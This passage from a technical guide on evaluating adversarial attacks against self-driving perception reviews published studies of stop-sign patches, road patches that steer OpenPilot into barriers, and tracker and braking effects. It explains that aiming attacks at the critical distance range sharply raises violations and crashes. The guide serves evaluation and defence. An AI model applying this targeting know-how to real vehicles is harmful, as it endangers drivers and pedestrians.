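Nguyen and colleagues list 23 attacks on detectors, 12 of which had public code. They managed to test five. They excluded the others because the code was outdated or the instructions were incomplete, and contacting the developers did not solve the problem. They rewrote TOG for a different software library and took DPatch from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so their results for these two may differ from those of the original versions.

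Retraining a defence can also make a comparison unfair. Halmosi and colleagues could not obtain the trained SegPGD-AT models, so they trained their own with the developers' code. If a retrained model performs poorly, the cause may be the retraining rather than the defence method.

Before using a rewritten attack, the evaluator should try to reproduce a published result on the original model. If that fails, the attack may still be useful, but the report should call it a reimplementation and should not treat a low success rate as evidence against the original attack.

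### The table to ask for

A reader should be able to see the checks alongside the final success rate. This invented example covers 500 frames on which a steering model meets its requirement without an attack. The budgets are L∞ limits in grey levels, and the passes are per frame at each budget:

| Attack | Access to the target | Passes | Median RMS change at budget 4 | Success at 2 | Success at 4 | Success at 8 | Success at 255 |
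|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, worst of 100 tries | Outputs | 100 | 4.0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 46% |
| PGD, 40 steps | Full | 80 | 3.7 | 12% | 31% | 58% | 100% |
| PGD, 400 steps, 5 starts | Full | 4,000 | 3.8 | 14% | 35% | 63% | 100% |
| The same with a second loss | Full | 4,000 | 3.6 | 17% | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Query attack | Outputs | 3,500 | 3.9 | 5% | 14% | 33% | 100% |
| Transfer from a named surrogate | None | 1 | 3.8 | 3% | 8% | 17% | 74% |
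| Worst result for each frame | Full | 11,681 | 3.7 | 19% | 43% | 71% | 100% |

At a budget of 4, the longer PGD search has a success rate 4 percentage points higher than the short one, so 40 steps were too few. The second loss adds another 3 points. The attacks without gradients do worse than PGD, so there is no sign that the gradients are uninformative. The model's estimated vulnerability at this budget is 43%, from the last row. The two rows with 4,000 passes allow a fair comparison of the two losses as attacks, because only the loss differs between them.

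## Testing whether the vehicle misbehaves

The invented steering model in the last table fails on 43% of frames, but a crash depends on many frames in succession. A car at 30 mph takes more than three seconds to cover the last 45 metres before a stop sign, so a detector running at 20 frames per second processes over 60 frames in which it could find the sign. Whether the misses lead to a violation depends on the tracker, the braking distance and how the car's movement changes later frames.

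### From missed frames to a missed sign

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, compare trackers by how many detections in a row start a track (the tracker's record of an object) and how many misses in a row delete it. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, starts a track after 4 detections and deletes it after 6 misses. Another tracker, from a research paper, also starts a track after 4 detections but deletes it only after 40 misses.

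Suppose an attack makes the detector miss the sign in each frame with probability 0.7, independently of the other frames. The probability that it misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. For forty frames, the probability is 0.7⁴⁰, less than one in a million.

But the six misses can start at any frame, so over 40 frames, or two seconds, the chance of at least one run of six misses is about 83%. Apollo's tracker then needs four detections in a row to start a new track, and the chance of getting them within the next 40 frames is about 20%. The same attack would therefore usually make the first tracker lose the sign, but it would almost never make the second lose it.

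Real misses are correlated because consecutive frames show the same sign in the same light from almost the same angle. Whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. In an extreme case, the detector might miss the sign throughout seven approaches in ten and detect it throughout the other three. The miss rate would still be 70%, but the chance of forty misses in a row would also be 70%. An evaluator should therefore record the sequence of hits and misses on each approach as well as the average miss rate.

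Losing the track matters only if the car has not yet started to brake when it needs to. With a constant deceleration a, a car at speed v needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Wang and colleagues use decelerations of 3.4 m/s² for safe braking and 6.0 m/s² for the hardest braking, which give these distances:

| Speed | Hardest braking | Safe braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
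| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

If a detector first finds the sign at 12 metres, a car travelling at 25 mph can stop in time by braking hard, but the detection comes too late in every other case.

Steering errors also take time to build up. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that limits how fast the steering can change. They calculated that misleading the system in a single frame at 45 mph moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. If the next frame is normal, the controller steers back. If the attack continues, the car turns and its camera sees the road from a new position, where the same perturbation may work better or worse. Recorded video cannot reproduce this feedback, because its frames stay the same whatever the model does.

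### Printed stop signs and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed the attacked signs at full size, set them up at the roadside on sunny days and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They then ran four object detectors on the videos and calculated a detection rate for each of nine distance ranges.

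The software applied these rates in a driving simulator. At each distance, it randomly deleted the simulator's own record of the sign as often as the real detector had missed the printed sign. A standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and the speed control from OpenPilot then drove the car.

The most effective of the five attacks succeeded 71.2% of the time at the component level, and the average was about 45%. Yet the simulated car did not cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance. Under one attack, for example, the detector YOLOv3 still detected the sign 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

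The 71.2% itself owes little to the attack. It is the average miss rate over the nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector, YOLOv2, could not find even a clean sign:

| Distance | Clean sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% |
| 20–45 m (five ranges) | 0% | 0% to 0.1% |

The same calculation gives a "success rate" of 66.4% for the clean sign. The attack adds less than 5 percentage points, and the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one between 10 and 20 metres.

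The absence of violations is also weak evidence of a low violation rate, because each condition had only ten runs. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in ten independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.26, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 26%.

Some of the zeros are doubtful for another reason. In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues include only conditions in which the unattacked car never ran the sign, which excludes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. A car travelling at 35 mph would have trouble stopping in time if its detector could not pick up even a clean sign beyond 20 metres.

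Deleting detections independently also favours the car. At a miss rate of 9.6%, as for YOLOv3 between 15 and 20 metres, the chance of six independent misses in a row is below one in a million. If all the misses instead fell in one approach out of ten, the car on that approach would not detect the sign anywhere in that range. Replaying whole recorded sequences in the simulator would measure the effect of this assumption.

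### The critical distance range

Detecting a sign from closer than the braking distance is too late to prevent a violation. Beyond a certain distance, the detector would miss the sign even without an attack. The critical distance range lies between these two limits, where a miss can change what the car does. Scores that count frames or images, including PASR, weight these misses the same as any others.

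Wang and colleagues aimed two of the attacks at this range and repeated the test. The table shows how often the detector YOLOv5 missed the sign:

| Distance | Original attack | Attack aimed at the critical range |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47% |
| 20–25 m | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 52% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 96% | 100% |

Over all distances, the component-level success rate against YOLOv5 rose from 41% to 62%. The effect on the car was much larger:

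| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, aimed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by an average of about 70 percentage points. At 35 mph the car needs 20 metres to stop, and the aimed attack on YOLOv5 hides the sign almost completely until the car is that close. At 25 mph the car can start braking as late as 10 metres from the sign, and by then the detector usually sees it. The 10% in that row is one violation in ten runs, which Wang and colleagues got only after modifying the attack further.

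The range depends on the car's settings. The main test used braking distances for the hardest braking. With safe braking at 35 mph, the car has to start braking 36 metres from the line, where the original attack works almost every time. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 35 mph test with safe braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with a tracker that starts tracking an object after three detections and deletes it after five misses.

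The result also differed for pedestrians. An existing printed T-shirt attack, not aimed at the critical range, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average. The rate depended strongly on speed. With YOLOv3, it was 0% at 25 mph and 80% at 35 mph. When Wang and colleagues aimed the attack at the critical range, the average rose to 82%. The finding that existing attacks do no harm at system level therefore applies to stop signs and a car that brakes hard. It does not extend to sign recognition in commercial cars, which they left for future work.

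### False objects beside the road

An attack can also sharply lower a detector's score without affecting the car's path. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021) compared detection precision with driving safety on 600 recorded street scenes. Two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, located objects in three dimensions from a pair of cameras. A planner then looked for a path to a point 15 metres ahead, in the same lane or a neighbouring one. The *safe driving rate* is the share of scenes in which the planner found a path and that path did not hit anything.

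The first attack perturbed the whole image by at most 4 grey levels. After a single step of 0.4 grey levels, DSGN's average precision on the easiest objects fell from 70.9% to 22.0%, and after three steps it was close to zero, but safety hardly changed. Even under the strongest version, four steps of 1 grey level, the safe driving rate in the same lane fell from 95.8% to 95.6%, a difference of about one scene.

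Zhang and colleagues found that the perturbation produced many false objects, almost all of them at the side of the road. The planner would not have routed the vehicle there anyway, so its path stayed the same. The researchers suspected that the busy texture of the roadside was easier to turn into false objects than smooth asphalt. When they replaced the roadside texture in example images with road surface texture, the false objects disappeared.

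The attack also shifted the boxes of real objects slightly. When a detection needs an IoU above 70% to count as correct, these shifts can lower average precision without affecting the vehicle's path.

For the second attack, Zhang and colleagues pasted a round patch with a radius of up to 38 pixels into the images. It had the opposite effect on Stereo R-CNN:

| Attack on Stereo R-CNN | Average precision, easy objects | Safe driving rate, same lane |
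|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 95.3% |
| Patch anywhere in the image | 53.2% | 80.1% |
| Patch in the part of the image ahead | 47.8% | 54.7% |

The patch created only a few false objects, but some of them appeared in the car's path. A patch placed randomly on the side the car was heading towards reduced the safe driving rate from 88.1% to 74.4%, averaged over the three manoeuvres. A patch elsewhere had no harmful effect.

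Most of this loss came from failed planning. With the patch ahead, the planner found a path in 57.5% of scenes, compared with 96.4% without an attack, and 4.7% of the paths it did find led to a collision. A real car without a path would probably brake, which can be dangerous in traffic but is different from hitting something. The safe driving rate combines failed planning and collisions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that precision and safety are decoupled. This is a reason not to estimate danger from precision, but it does not mean that faint perturbations are harmless. The strongest perturbation raised Stereo R-CNN's collision rate on moves to the right-hand lane from 3.3% to 11.3%. That perturbation was designed to increase the detector's overall error, whereas the patch was designed to create objects at chosen positions. A faint perturbation designed to create objects might do more harm.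 Each scene also involved only one round of planning, so neither attack had to keep working as the car moved.

### Out of the lane in less than a second

Sato and colleagues place a patch with dirt-like markings on the road to mislead OpenPilot's lane detection. They count the attack as successful if the car moves 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. They based the distances on how much room a car has in its lane. A car 2.13 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre highway lane has 0.735 metres to spare on each side. The time limit is a common estimate of the average driver's reaction time.

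The attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time in 80 scenarios from recorded drives, with the patch added digitally. Successful attacks took 0.9 seconds on average, so a driver who reacted only when the car began to drift would usually be too late. The attack needs a large area, though. It succeeded in every scenario with a 36-metre patch, but in only 66% with a 12-metre patch.

Sato and colleagues then ran the attack with a 70-metre-long patch in a closed-loop simulator. The car started from 18 positions, ten times each, on a highway and on a local road. It hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

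The last test used a real Toyota Camry at 28 mph on a quiet dead-end road, with cardboard boxes next to the lane. Values recorded during a simulated attack replaced the output of the lane-detection model, so no patch was needed on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The Camry's forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten collisions, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Its automatic emergency braking never activated.

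The trials show that wrong lane lines can cause a collision despite these safety features. A separate test with a printed road at one-twelfth scale showed that a printed patch can produce wrong lane lines, changing OpenPilot's steering command from 0.9° right to 24.5° left. The camera in that test was stationary, and no test combined a printed patch with a moving car, so the collision rate for the complete attack could be lower than 100%.

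### Drivers and emergency braking

The Camry trials included emergency braking but no driver who tried to take over. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated both in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They connected a newer version of OpenPilot to a driving simulator and had the car approach slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations, such as a lead vehicle braking or another car cutting in. They ran each situation ten times from each of two starting distances, for a total of 120 runs per type of attack.

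Chen and colleagues also changed the model's output directly, by amounts taken from earlier patch attacks. They made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away, altered the curvature of the path by 3%, or did both. Without any intervention, every attacked run ended in an accident. The interventions prevented these shares of the accidents:

| Intervention | False distance | False curvature | Both |
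|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The limits on commands block acceleration and braking outside a safe range. Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance, but only if the attack could not reach the braking system's sensor. Steering attacks were harder to stop. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 78% of the accidents caused by false curvature, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%.

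Against the combined attack, the driver alone did better than the driver with all the other interventions, possibly because of how the command limits interact with the driver. Adding the limits to the driver reduced the prevention rate from 69% to 38%, and then adding emergency braking raised it to 52%. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the worse result to emergency braking, which takes priority over the driver's actions.

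The simulated emergency braking also started much earlier than the Camry's. By its formula, a car at 50 mph may apply 90% of its braking power when a collision is still 5.9 seconds away. The 100% in the table is what an early and independent brake can achieve. A production system that brakes later to avoid false alarms would probably prevent fewer accidents.

Twelve of the 120 runs without an attack also ended in an accident, ten of them in the scenario where the lead vehicle suddenly stops, so some of the accidents under attack would probably have happened anyway.

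### End-to-end agents on a simulated route

End-to-end agents have no separate tracker to examine, so a closed-loop test is the most direct way to measure the effect of an attack. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The attacks targeted only the cameras.

They used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, and a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route with one collision and one red light therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The table shows some of the results for Transfuser:

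| Attack | Driving score | Route completed | Infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | None |
| Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 65% | 11 collisions, 3 red lights |
| Strong electromagnetic interference in every frame | 0.26 | 0.3% | None |
| False objects (ε = 4) in every frame | 23.4 | 100% | 3 collisions |
| False objects (ε = 4) in every fourth frame | 1.1 | 38% | 7 collisions |

The car received almost the same score under blur and strong interference. It drove more than 700 metres and hit eleven things when the images were blurred. The interference, which put coloured stripes across the images, left it stuck after three metres, having committed no infractions. Reporting collisions and route completion separately shows this difference.

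In the last two rows, attacking a quarter of the frames unexpectedly did more damage than attacking all of them. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the timing of the perturbations matters. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since each setting seems to have had only one run. The traffic in CARLA varies from run to run, and a single collision with another vehicle reduces the score from 100 to 60.

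Interfuser's results support the same conclusion. Without an attack, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time and scored 74, yet it scored 100 in three of the nine tests with interference. The interference is unlikely to have improved its driving, so differences of this size are weak evidence of an attack's effect. Its drop to 1.5 under continuous blur is stronger evidence, especially as Transfuser's score also collapsed.

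### Planned paths from a false map

Some evaluations stop at the planned path and don't test how the vehicle moves. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, evaluated MIRAGE this way. MIRAGE changes the appearance of a scene, for example with shadows or wet surfaces, to attack MapTR, a model that maps lane dividers and road edges from six camera images. One version of the attack is meant to remove road edges from the map, and the other to add false ones. For each version, a planner then searched for a path on the resulting maps of 100 scenes.

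The evaluation used three planning measures. A plan is *unsafe* if its path costs more, by the planner's own calculation, than the path on the clean map. It is *off-road* if it crosses a road edge that the model had found in the clean images. A *false stop* is a path that ends more than 5 metres before its goal or lies more than 3.5 metres to the side of the clean path. The table compares MIRAGE with PGD and an existing patch attack:

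| Goal | Attack | Unsafe plan | Off-road | False stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove road edges | MIRAGE | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| | PGD | 95% | 55% | 34% |
| | Patch | 95% | 39% | 20% |
| Add road edges | MIRAGE | 93% | 15% | 33% |
| | PGD | 92% | 11% | 25% |
| | Patch | 87% | 3% | 5% |

The unsafe-plan rate is practically useless here because it counts a plan as unsafe after any increase in cost, however small. The patch meant to add road edges left their average number almost unchanged, yet 87% of the plans made with the patch present counted as unsafe. The off-road and false-stop rates distinguish between the attacks much better.

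These two rates also need a baseline. On unaltered images, 24% to 28% of plans went off the road in two groups of 50 scenes chosen because the mapping model did especially badly on them. The rate is presumably lower for ordinary scenes, but the evaluation does not include it. The off-road measure also uses the model's prediction on the unaltered image as its reference, so a plan that crosses a road edge that the model predicted wrongly counts as leaving the road.

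This test uses static scenes, and the 52% is the share of them that produced a bad plan. A moving car that plans a bad path from one frame will plan again a fraction of a second later, from a different position and perhaps in different light. A closed-loop test would be needed to show how many of the bad plans a car would follow for long enough to leave the road.

### Choosing scenarios, outcomes and the number of runs

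In a useful scenario, the vehicle behaves correctly without the attack, and the attacked object affects how it should drive. For a stop sign, the evaluator can calculate the braking distance at each speed and check that the detector normally finds a clean sign from well beyond that distance. The test should cover several speeds, approach positions and light conditions, with both gentle and hard braking. It should also vary the tracker settings, since changing the missed-frame limit from six to five can alter the result.

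The outcome should describe what the vehicle did in physical terms. Recording only whether a car crossed the stop line gives the same result for one that stops 10 centimetres too late and one that drives through at full speed, so the distance past the line is worth recording too. For collisions, the impact speed distinguishes severe failures from milder ones. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². If it starts braking only 10 metres from a pedestrian, it hits the pedestrian at about 17 mph, compared with 30 mph if it doesn't brake.

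Testers should count needless braking and blocked routes separately from crashes. Otherwise, an attack that makes a car stand still may look as dangerous as one that causes a crash, or may not appear in the results at all.

The number of runs depends on how small a failure rate the evaluator wants to rule out. If n independent runs produce no failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n once n is larger than about 30:

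| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The same formula works in reverse for the Camry trials, where ten collisions in ten runs are compatible with a true collision rate as low as 74%. Comparing two attacks takes more runs. An evaluator needs about 200 runs for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

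Repeated runs of the same situation may give less information than the same number of independent runs. Chen and colleagues ran each attack 120 times, with ten repeats of each of 12 situations. Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented all 120 accidents caused by false distances. If the runs are independent, the true accident rate with this braking is probably below 2.5%. If the ten repeats of each situation always end the same way, there are only 12 independent observations, and the bound rises to 22%. Varying the traffic, starting position and light in every run is better than repeating one set-up.

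It also helps to run each situation twice from the same starting state, once with the attack and once without, so that the evaluator can count the situations in which only the attacked car failed. In a simulator with random traffic, both runs should use the same random seed, although the traffic will still diverge once the two cars behave differently.

### What simulators leave out

The bounds above cover only chance variation within a simulator. More runs cannot reduce the difference between the simulator and a road.

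Part of this difference comes from the images. A simulated camera may render a printed patch too sharply or in the wrong colours, and it may lack glare, dirt and motion blur. Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this by measuring detection rates on real signs, but they used a phone camera in sunshine. Chen and colleagues could not vary the lighting, because changing it made OpenPilot malfunction even without an attack, but they could vary the road's grip. When they cut the grip by three quarters, as on ice, a driver, the command limits and emergency braking prevented only 18% of the accidents from false curvature, compared with 47% on a dry road.

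Timing is another gap. In the AD² tests, the simulator paused at every step until the agent responded, so a slow model had no disadvantage. A real car keeps moving while the model computes, and at 35 mph it travels 1.6 metres in a tenth of a second.

Simulated vehicles often lack backups that real ones have. A stored map may already contain the stop sign, and radar or lidar may detect a pedestrian the camera missed. Leaving these backups out makes an attack look more dangerous than it is. Including an idealised brake or a driver who always reacts after exactly 2.5 seconds makes it look less dangerous than it is.

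An evaluator can check the simulator by repeating a few of its runs with a real car on a closed track, using foam or cardboard obstacles. These runs should include some in which the simulated car crashed and some in which it didn't. If the real car stops detecting the sign at about the same distance and brakes at about the same point, the evaluator has a reason to trust the hundreds of simulated runs that would be too slow or too dangerous to repeat.

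## When the score improves and the harm does not

Closed-loop tests are too slow to run for every comparison, so evaluators mostly use surrogate metrics, which are quick to compute and stand in for an outcome that is hard to measure. Examples include loss of mAP, attack success rate and steering deviation. These metrics become less reliable when people start to optimise them, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

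A simple calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose a score and the actual harm have a correlation of r over a set of attacked clips, and the relationship is linear. If a clip's score is k standard deviations above the average, its harm is on average only

$$r \times k$$

standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.5, a clip whose score is 3 standard deviations above average has an expected harm of 1.5. The rest of its high score comes from errors that do no harm. This formula covers clips picked from an existing set. An attacker who searches for new perturbations can widen the gap, because the search may find harmless errors that hardly ever occurred in that set.

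### Attackers, developers and evaluators

An attacker can raise an attack's score by causing errors that don't affect driving. For example, false objects beside the road lower a detector's precision but may leave the vehicle's path unchanged.

Developers can tune a model to a score without making it drive better. Researchers often score a planner, for example, by the average distance between its path on a recorded drive and the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a small network matched the best results on this score with only the car's speed and acceleration as input and no view of the road.

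Wang and colleagues compared this distance with driving scores from a closed-loop simulator for seven planners and found no significant correlation (−0.36). The planner with the smallest distance had the second-lowest driving score. A newer score that checks for collisions, road edges and progress did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight planners. A shorter formula with three of its five parts also reached 0.90, but it was tested on the same eight planners whose results had suggested it, so it would need to be tested on new planners to find out whether it works as well.

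Evaluators run a similar risk whenever they choose a metric or threshold after seeing the results. Take two invented attacks on a steering model:

| Deviation required for success | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 80% | 50% |
| 10° | 40% | 42% |
| 15° | 5% | 30% |

An evaluator can favor P by choosing a threshold of 5°, or Q by choosing 15°. Both success rates would be correct, but a reader who saw only one row could not tell that the ranking depends on the threshold.

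### What each score rewards

Before using a score, an evaluator can ask what an attack or a model would look like if somebody optimised it without caring about driving:

| Score | An attack with a high score and little harm | A model that looks robust but drives badly |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the clean steering prediction | Steering that wobbles left and right within the lane | A model that ignores the camera |
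| Adversarial gain | A tiny perturbation with a tiny effect | A model that ignores the camera |
| Loss of mAP | False boxes on the pavement | A detector whose correct boxes keep their order but fall below the planner's confidence threshold |
| Practical attack success rate (PASR) | One distant pedestrian hidden in each crowded frame | A detector that fills the frame with boxes |
| Loss of pixel accuracy | Wrong labels across the sky and buildings | A model that labels the road and sky well but drops distant pedestrians |
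| Relative depth error | Wrong distances for buildings far from the road | A model that outputs the same depths for every frame |
| Collision rate | Gentle bumps at walking pace | A car that hardly moves |

An evaluator can test a proposed score by calculating it for some of these cases before running any attack.

### Lane accuracy and lateral deviation

Lane detection shows how far a popular score can differ from driving results. Most researchers in this field use the scoring rules of the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge. *Accuracy* is the share of sampled image rows in which the detected line lies within 20 pixels of the true one. The *F1 score* counts whole lines. A detected line is correct if its accuracy exceeds 85%, and F1 combines precision and recall:

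$$F_1 = \frac{2}{1/\text{precision} + 1/\text{recall}}$$

The 20-pixel limit has no fixed meaning on the road. If a lane 3.6 metres wide spans 600 pixels just in front of the car and 60 pixels farther ahead, 20 pixels correspond to 12 cm in the first place and 1.2 metres in the second. The direction of the error matters too:

| Detected lines | Accuracy | Position of the lane centre |
|---|---|---|
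| Both lines 25 pixels too far out | 0% | Correct |
| Both lines 19 pixels too far right | 100% | 1.1 metres too far right where the lane is 60 pixels wide |

In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) compared these scores with what the car does. They took 100 one-second clips from recorded drives at more than 30 mph and labelled the lane lines by hand. They then connected each of four lane detectors to OpenPilot's steering control. After every step, the software calculated the car's new position and warped the recorded image to match it. For the attacks, Sato and Chen put a 36-metre patch on the road, with a pattern designed to shift the average position of the detected lines left or right.

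Their main measure is the *end-to-end lateral deviation* (E2E-LD), the car's greatest distance from the lane centre during the test:

$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|$$

Here L is the car's sideways position, C is the position of the lane centre and T_E is the length of the test, which was one second. The table gives the averages for the four detectors:

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | F1, no attack | E2E-LD, no attack | Accuracy, attack | F1, attack | E2E-LD, attack |
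|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

Under attack, PolyLaneNet kept the car closest to the centre but had the lowest F1 score. It fits a smooth curve to each line, and in example images its predicted lines stayed roughly parallel to the real ones even when they were more than 20 pixels away. SCNN labels individual pixels, and the attack bent its lines sharply. Ranking the four detectors by accuracy matched their driving results better than ranking them by F1, with only PolyLaneNet out of place.

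An earlier paper, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021), found a larger conflict between accuracy and driving outcomes. It also tested an attack that draws a line on the road. LaneATT had the highest accuracy under this attack, at 78%, compared with 68% for PolyLaneNet. But in simulated driving, the attack pushed the car at least 0.735 metres in the attacker's intended direction in 90% of cases with LaneATT and 30% with PolyLaneNet. However, the accuracy figures came from a different dataset than the driving results, and the driving clips showed mostly straight highways, which suit PolyLaneNet.

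### Reading the correlations

In the 2022 study, Sato and Chen also calculated how well each score predicted E2E-LD across the 100 clips. They added a cheaper measure, the *per-frame simulated lateral deviation* (PSLD). It uses the detected lines for one step only, then lets the simulated car follow the true lane centre for the remaining steps:

$$\text{PSLD} = \frac{1}{T_p} \max_{1 \le t \le T_p} |\tilde L_t - C_t|$$

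L̃ is the simulated sideways position and T_p is the number of steps, which was 10 in the main results. The calculation needs only one camera image, so developers could monitor it during training. The correlations with E2E-LD were:

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | PSLD, no attack | Accuracy, attack | PSLD, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | −0.65 | 0.93 | −0.13 | 0.96 |
| UltraFast | −0.58 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.93 |
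| PolyLaneNet | −0.60 | 0.49 | −0.27 | 0.97 |
| LaneATT | −0.57 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Without an attack, the printed correlations of accuracy and F1 with E2E-LD are all −0.55 or below. E2E-LD is the car's distance from the lane centre, so a negative correlation means that the car stayed closer to the centre on clips with higher accuracy, as it should if accuracy is a useful score. Sato and Chen draw the opposite conclusion, treating the negative correlations as evidence that optimising accuracy may have made driving worse. PSLD is also a distance, so its correlation should be positive. Without an attack, the average correlation is −0.60 for accuracy and 0.59 for PSLD, so accuracy predicted deviation about as well as PSLD did.

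The same interpretation affects their search for better thresholds. They tried thresholds from 5 to 50 pixels and looked for the highest correlation between F1 and E2E-LD, which favours values near zero over strongly negative ones. Without an attack, this led them to a threshold of 5 pixels, where F1 had almost no relationship with deviation, even though the original threshold of 20 pixels was better.

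The results under attack are much stronger evidence against relying on accuracy. Its average correlation with deviation shrinks to −0.14, and even the strongest correlation, −0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation between clips. An evaluator who validated accuracy on normal driving would have good reason to trust it, but would then be using it under attack, where it hardly tracks deviation.

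PSLD's excellent results under attack come partly from the way Sato and Chen calculated it. They used frames from the recorded human drive for normal driving, but for the attacks they used frames from the simulated drive, in which the patch had already moved the car off centre. PSLD under attack therefore includes some of the deviation it is supposed to predict, and calculating it this way requires the closed-loop simulation it is meant to replace. It is still an open question whether PSLD predicts deviation under attack from recorded frames alone.

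The printed PSLD values seem inconsistent with the formula. With 10 steps, SCNN's value of 0.58 metres under attack would mean a largest deviation of 5.8 metres, but the car moved only 0.48 metres in the full test. The values are probably sums over several frames. If so, they could still be used to compare detectors, but another evaluator could not reproduce them from the formula.

### A higher score and a larger deviation

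Sato and Chen trained the detectors further on another 100 clips from the same collection of drives, because the original training images came from a different dataset. PolyLaneNet changed the most:

| PolyLaneNet | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| E2E-LD, no attack | 0.20 m | 0.13 m |
| Accuracy, attack | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| F1, attack | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| E2E-LD, attack | 0.38 m | 0.54 m |

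Under attack, both scores rose, and so did the car's deviation. A developer who measured progress by F1 under attack would have seen the score more than double while the attack became more dangerous.

The extra training also weakens the claim that accuracy ranks detectors wrongly. SCNN now had the smallest deviation under attack (0.52 metres) and the highest accuracy (0.67), and PolyLaneNet came second on both. Sato and Chen still describe PolyLaneNet as the most robust detector, which their new figures contradict. Some of the original disagreement between accuracy and deviation therefore came from testing detectors on unfamiliar images. Across individual clips, however, accuracy still had almost no correlation with deviation under attack (−0.09 to 0.14).

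### Small perception errors that cause a collision

A perception score can miss danger even when it tracks driving performance well on average, because a few badly timed errors may be enough to cause a collision. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors by altering the list of vehicles that the tracker and planner received, rather than the camera images. They looked for the highest perception score at which the planner still failed a driving requirement, such as avoiding collisions.

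The search begins by deleting one vehicle at a time from the detections for a whole simulated drive. If a deletion causes a collision, the search shortens it step by step to find the shortest gap that still causes one. It then restores some of the missing detections at random and adds small errors in position and direction. It keeps a change only if the perception score rises and the planner still fails.

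One of their scores was the *nuScenes detection score* (NDS), which comes from a widely used driving dataset:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{mAP} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(1 - \min(1, e_k)\big)\right]$$

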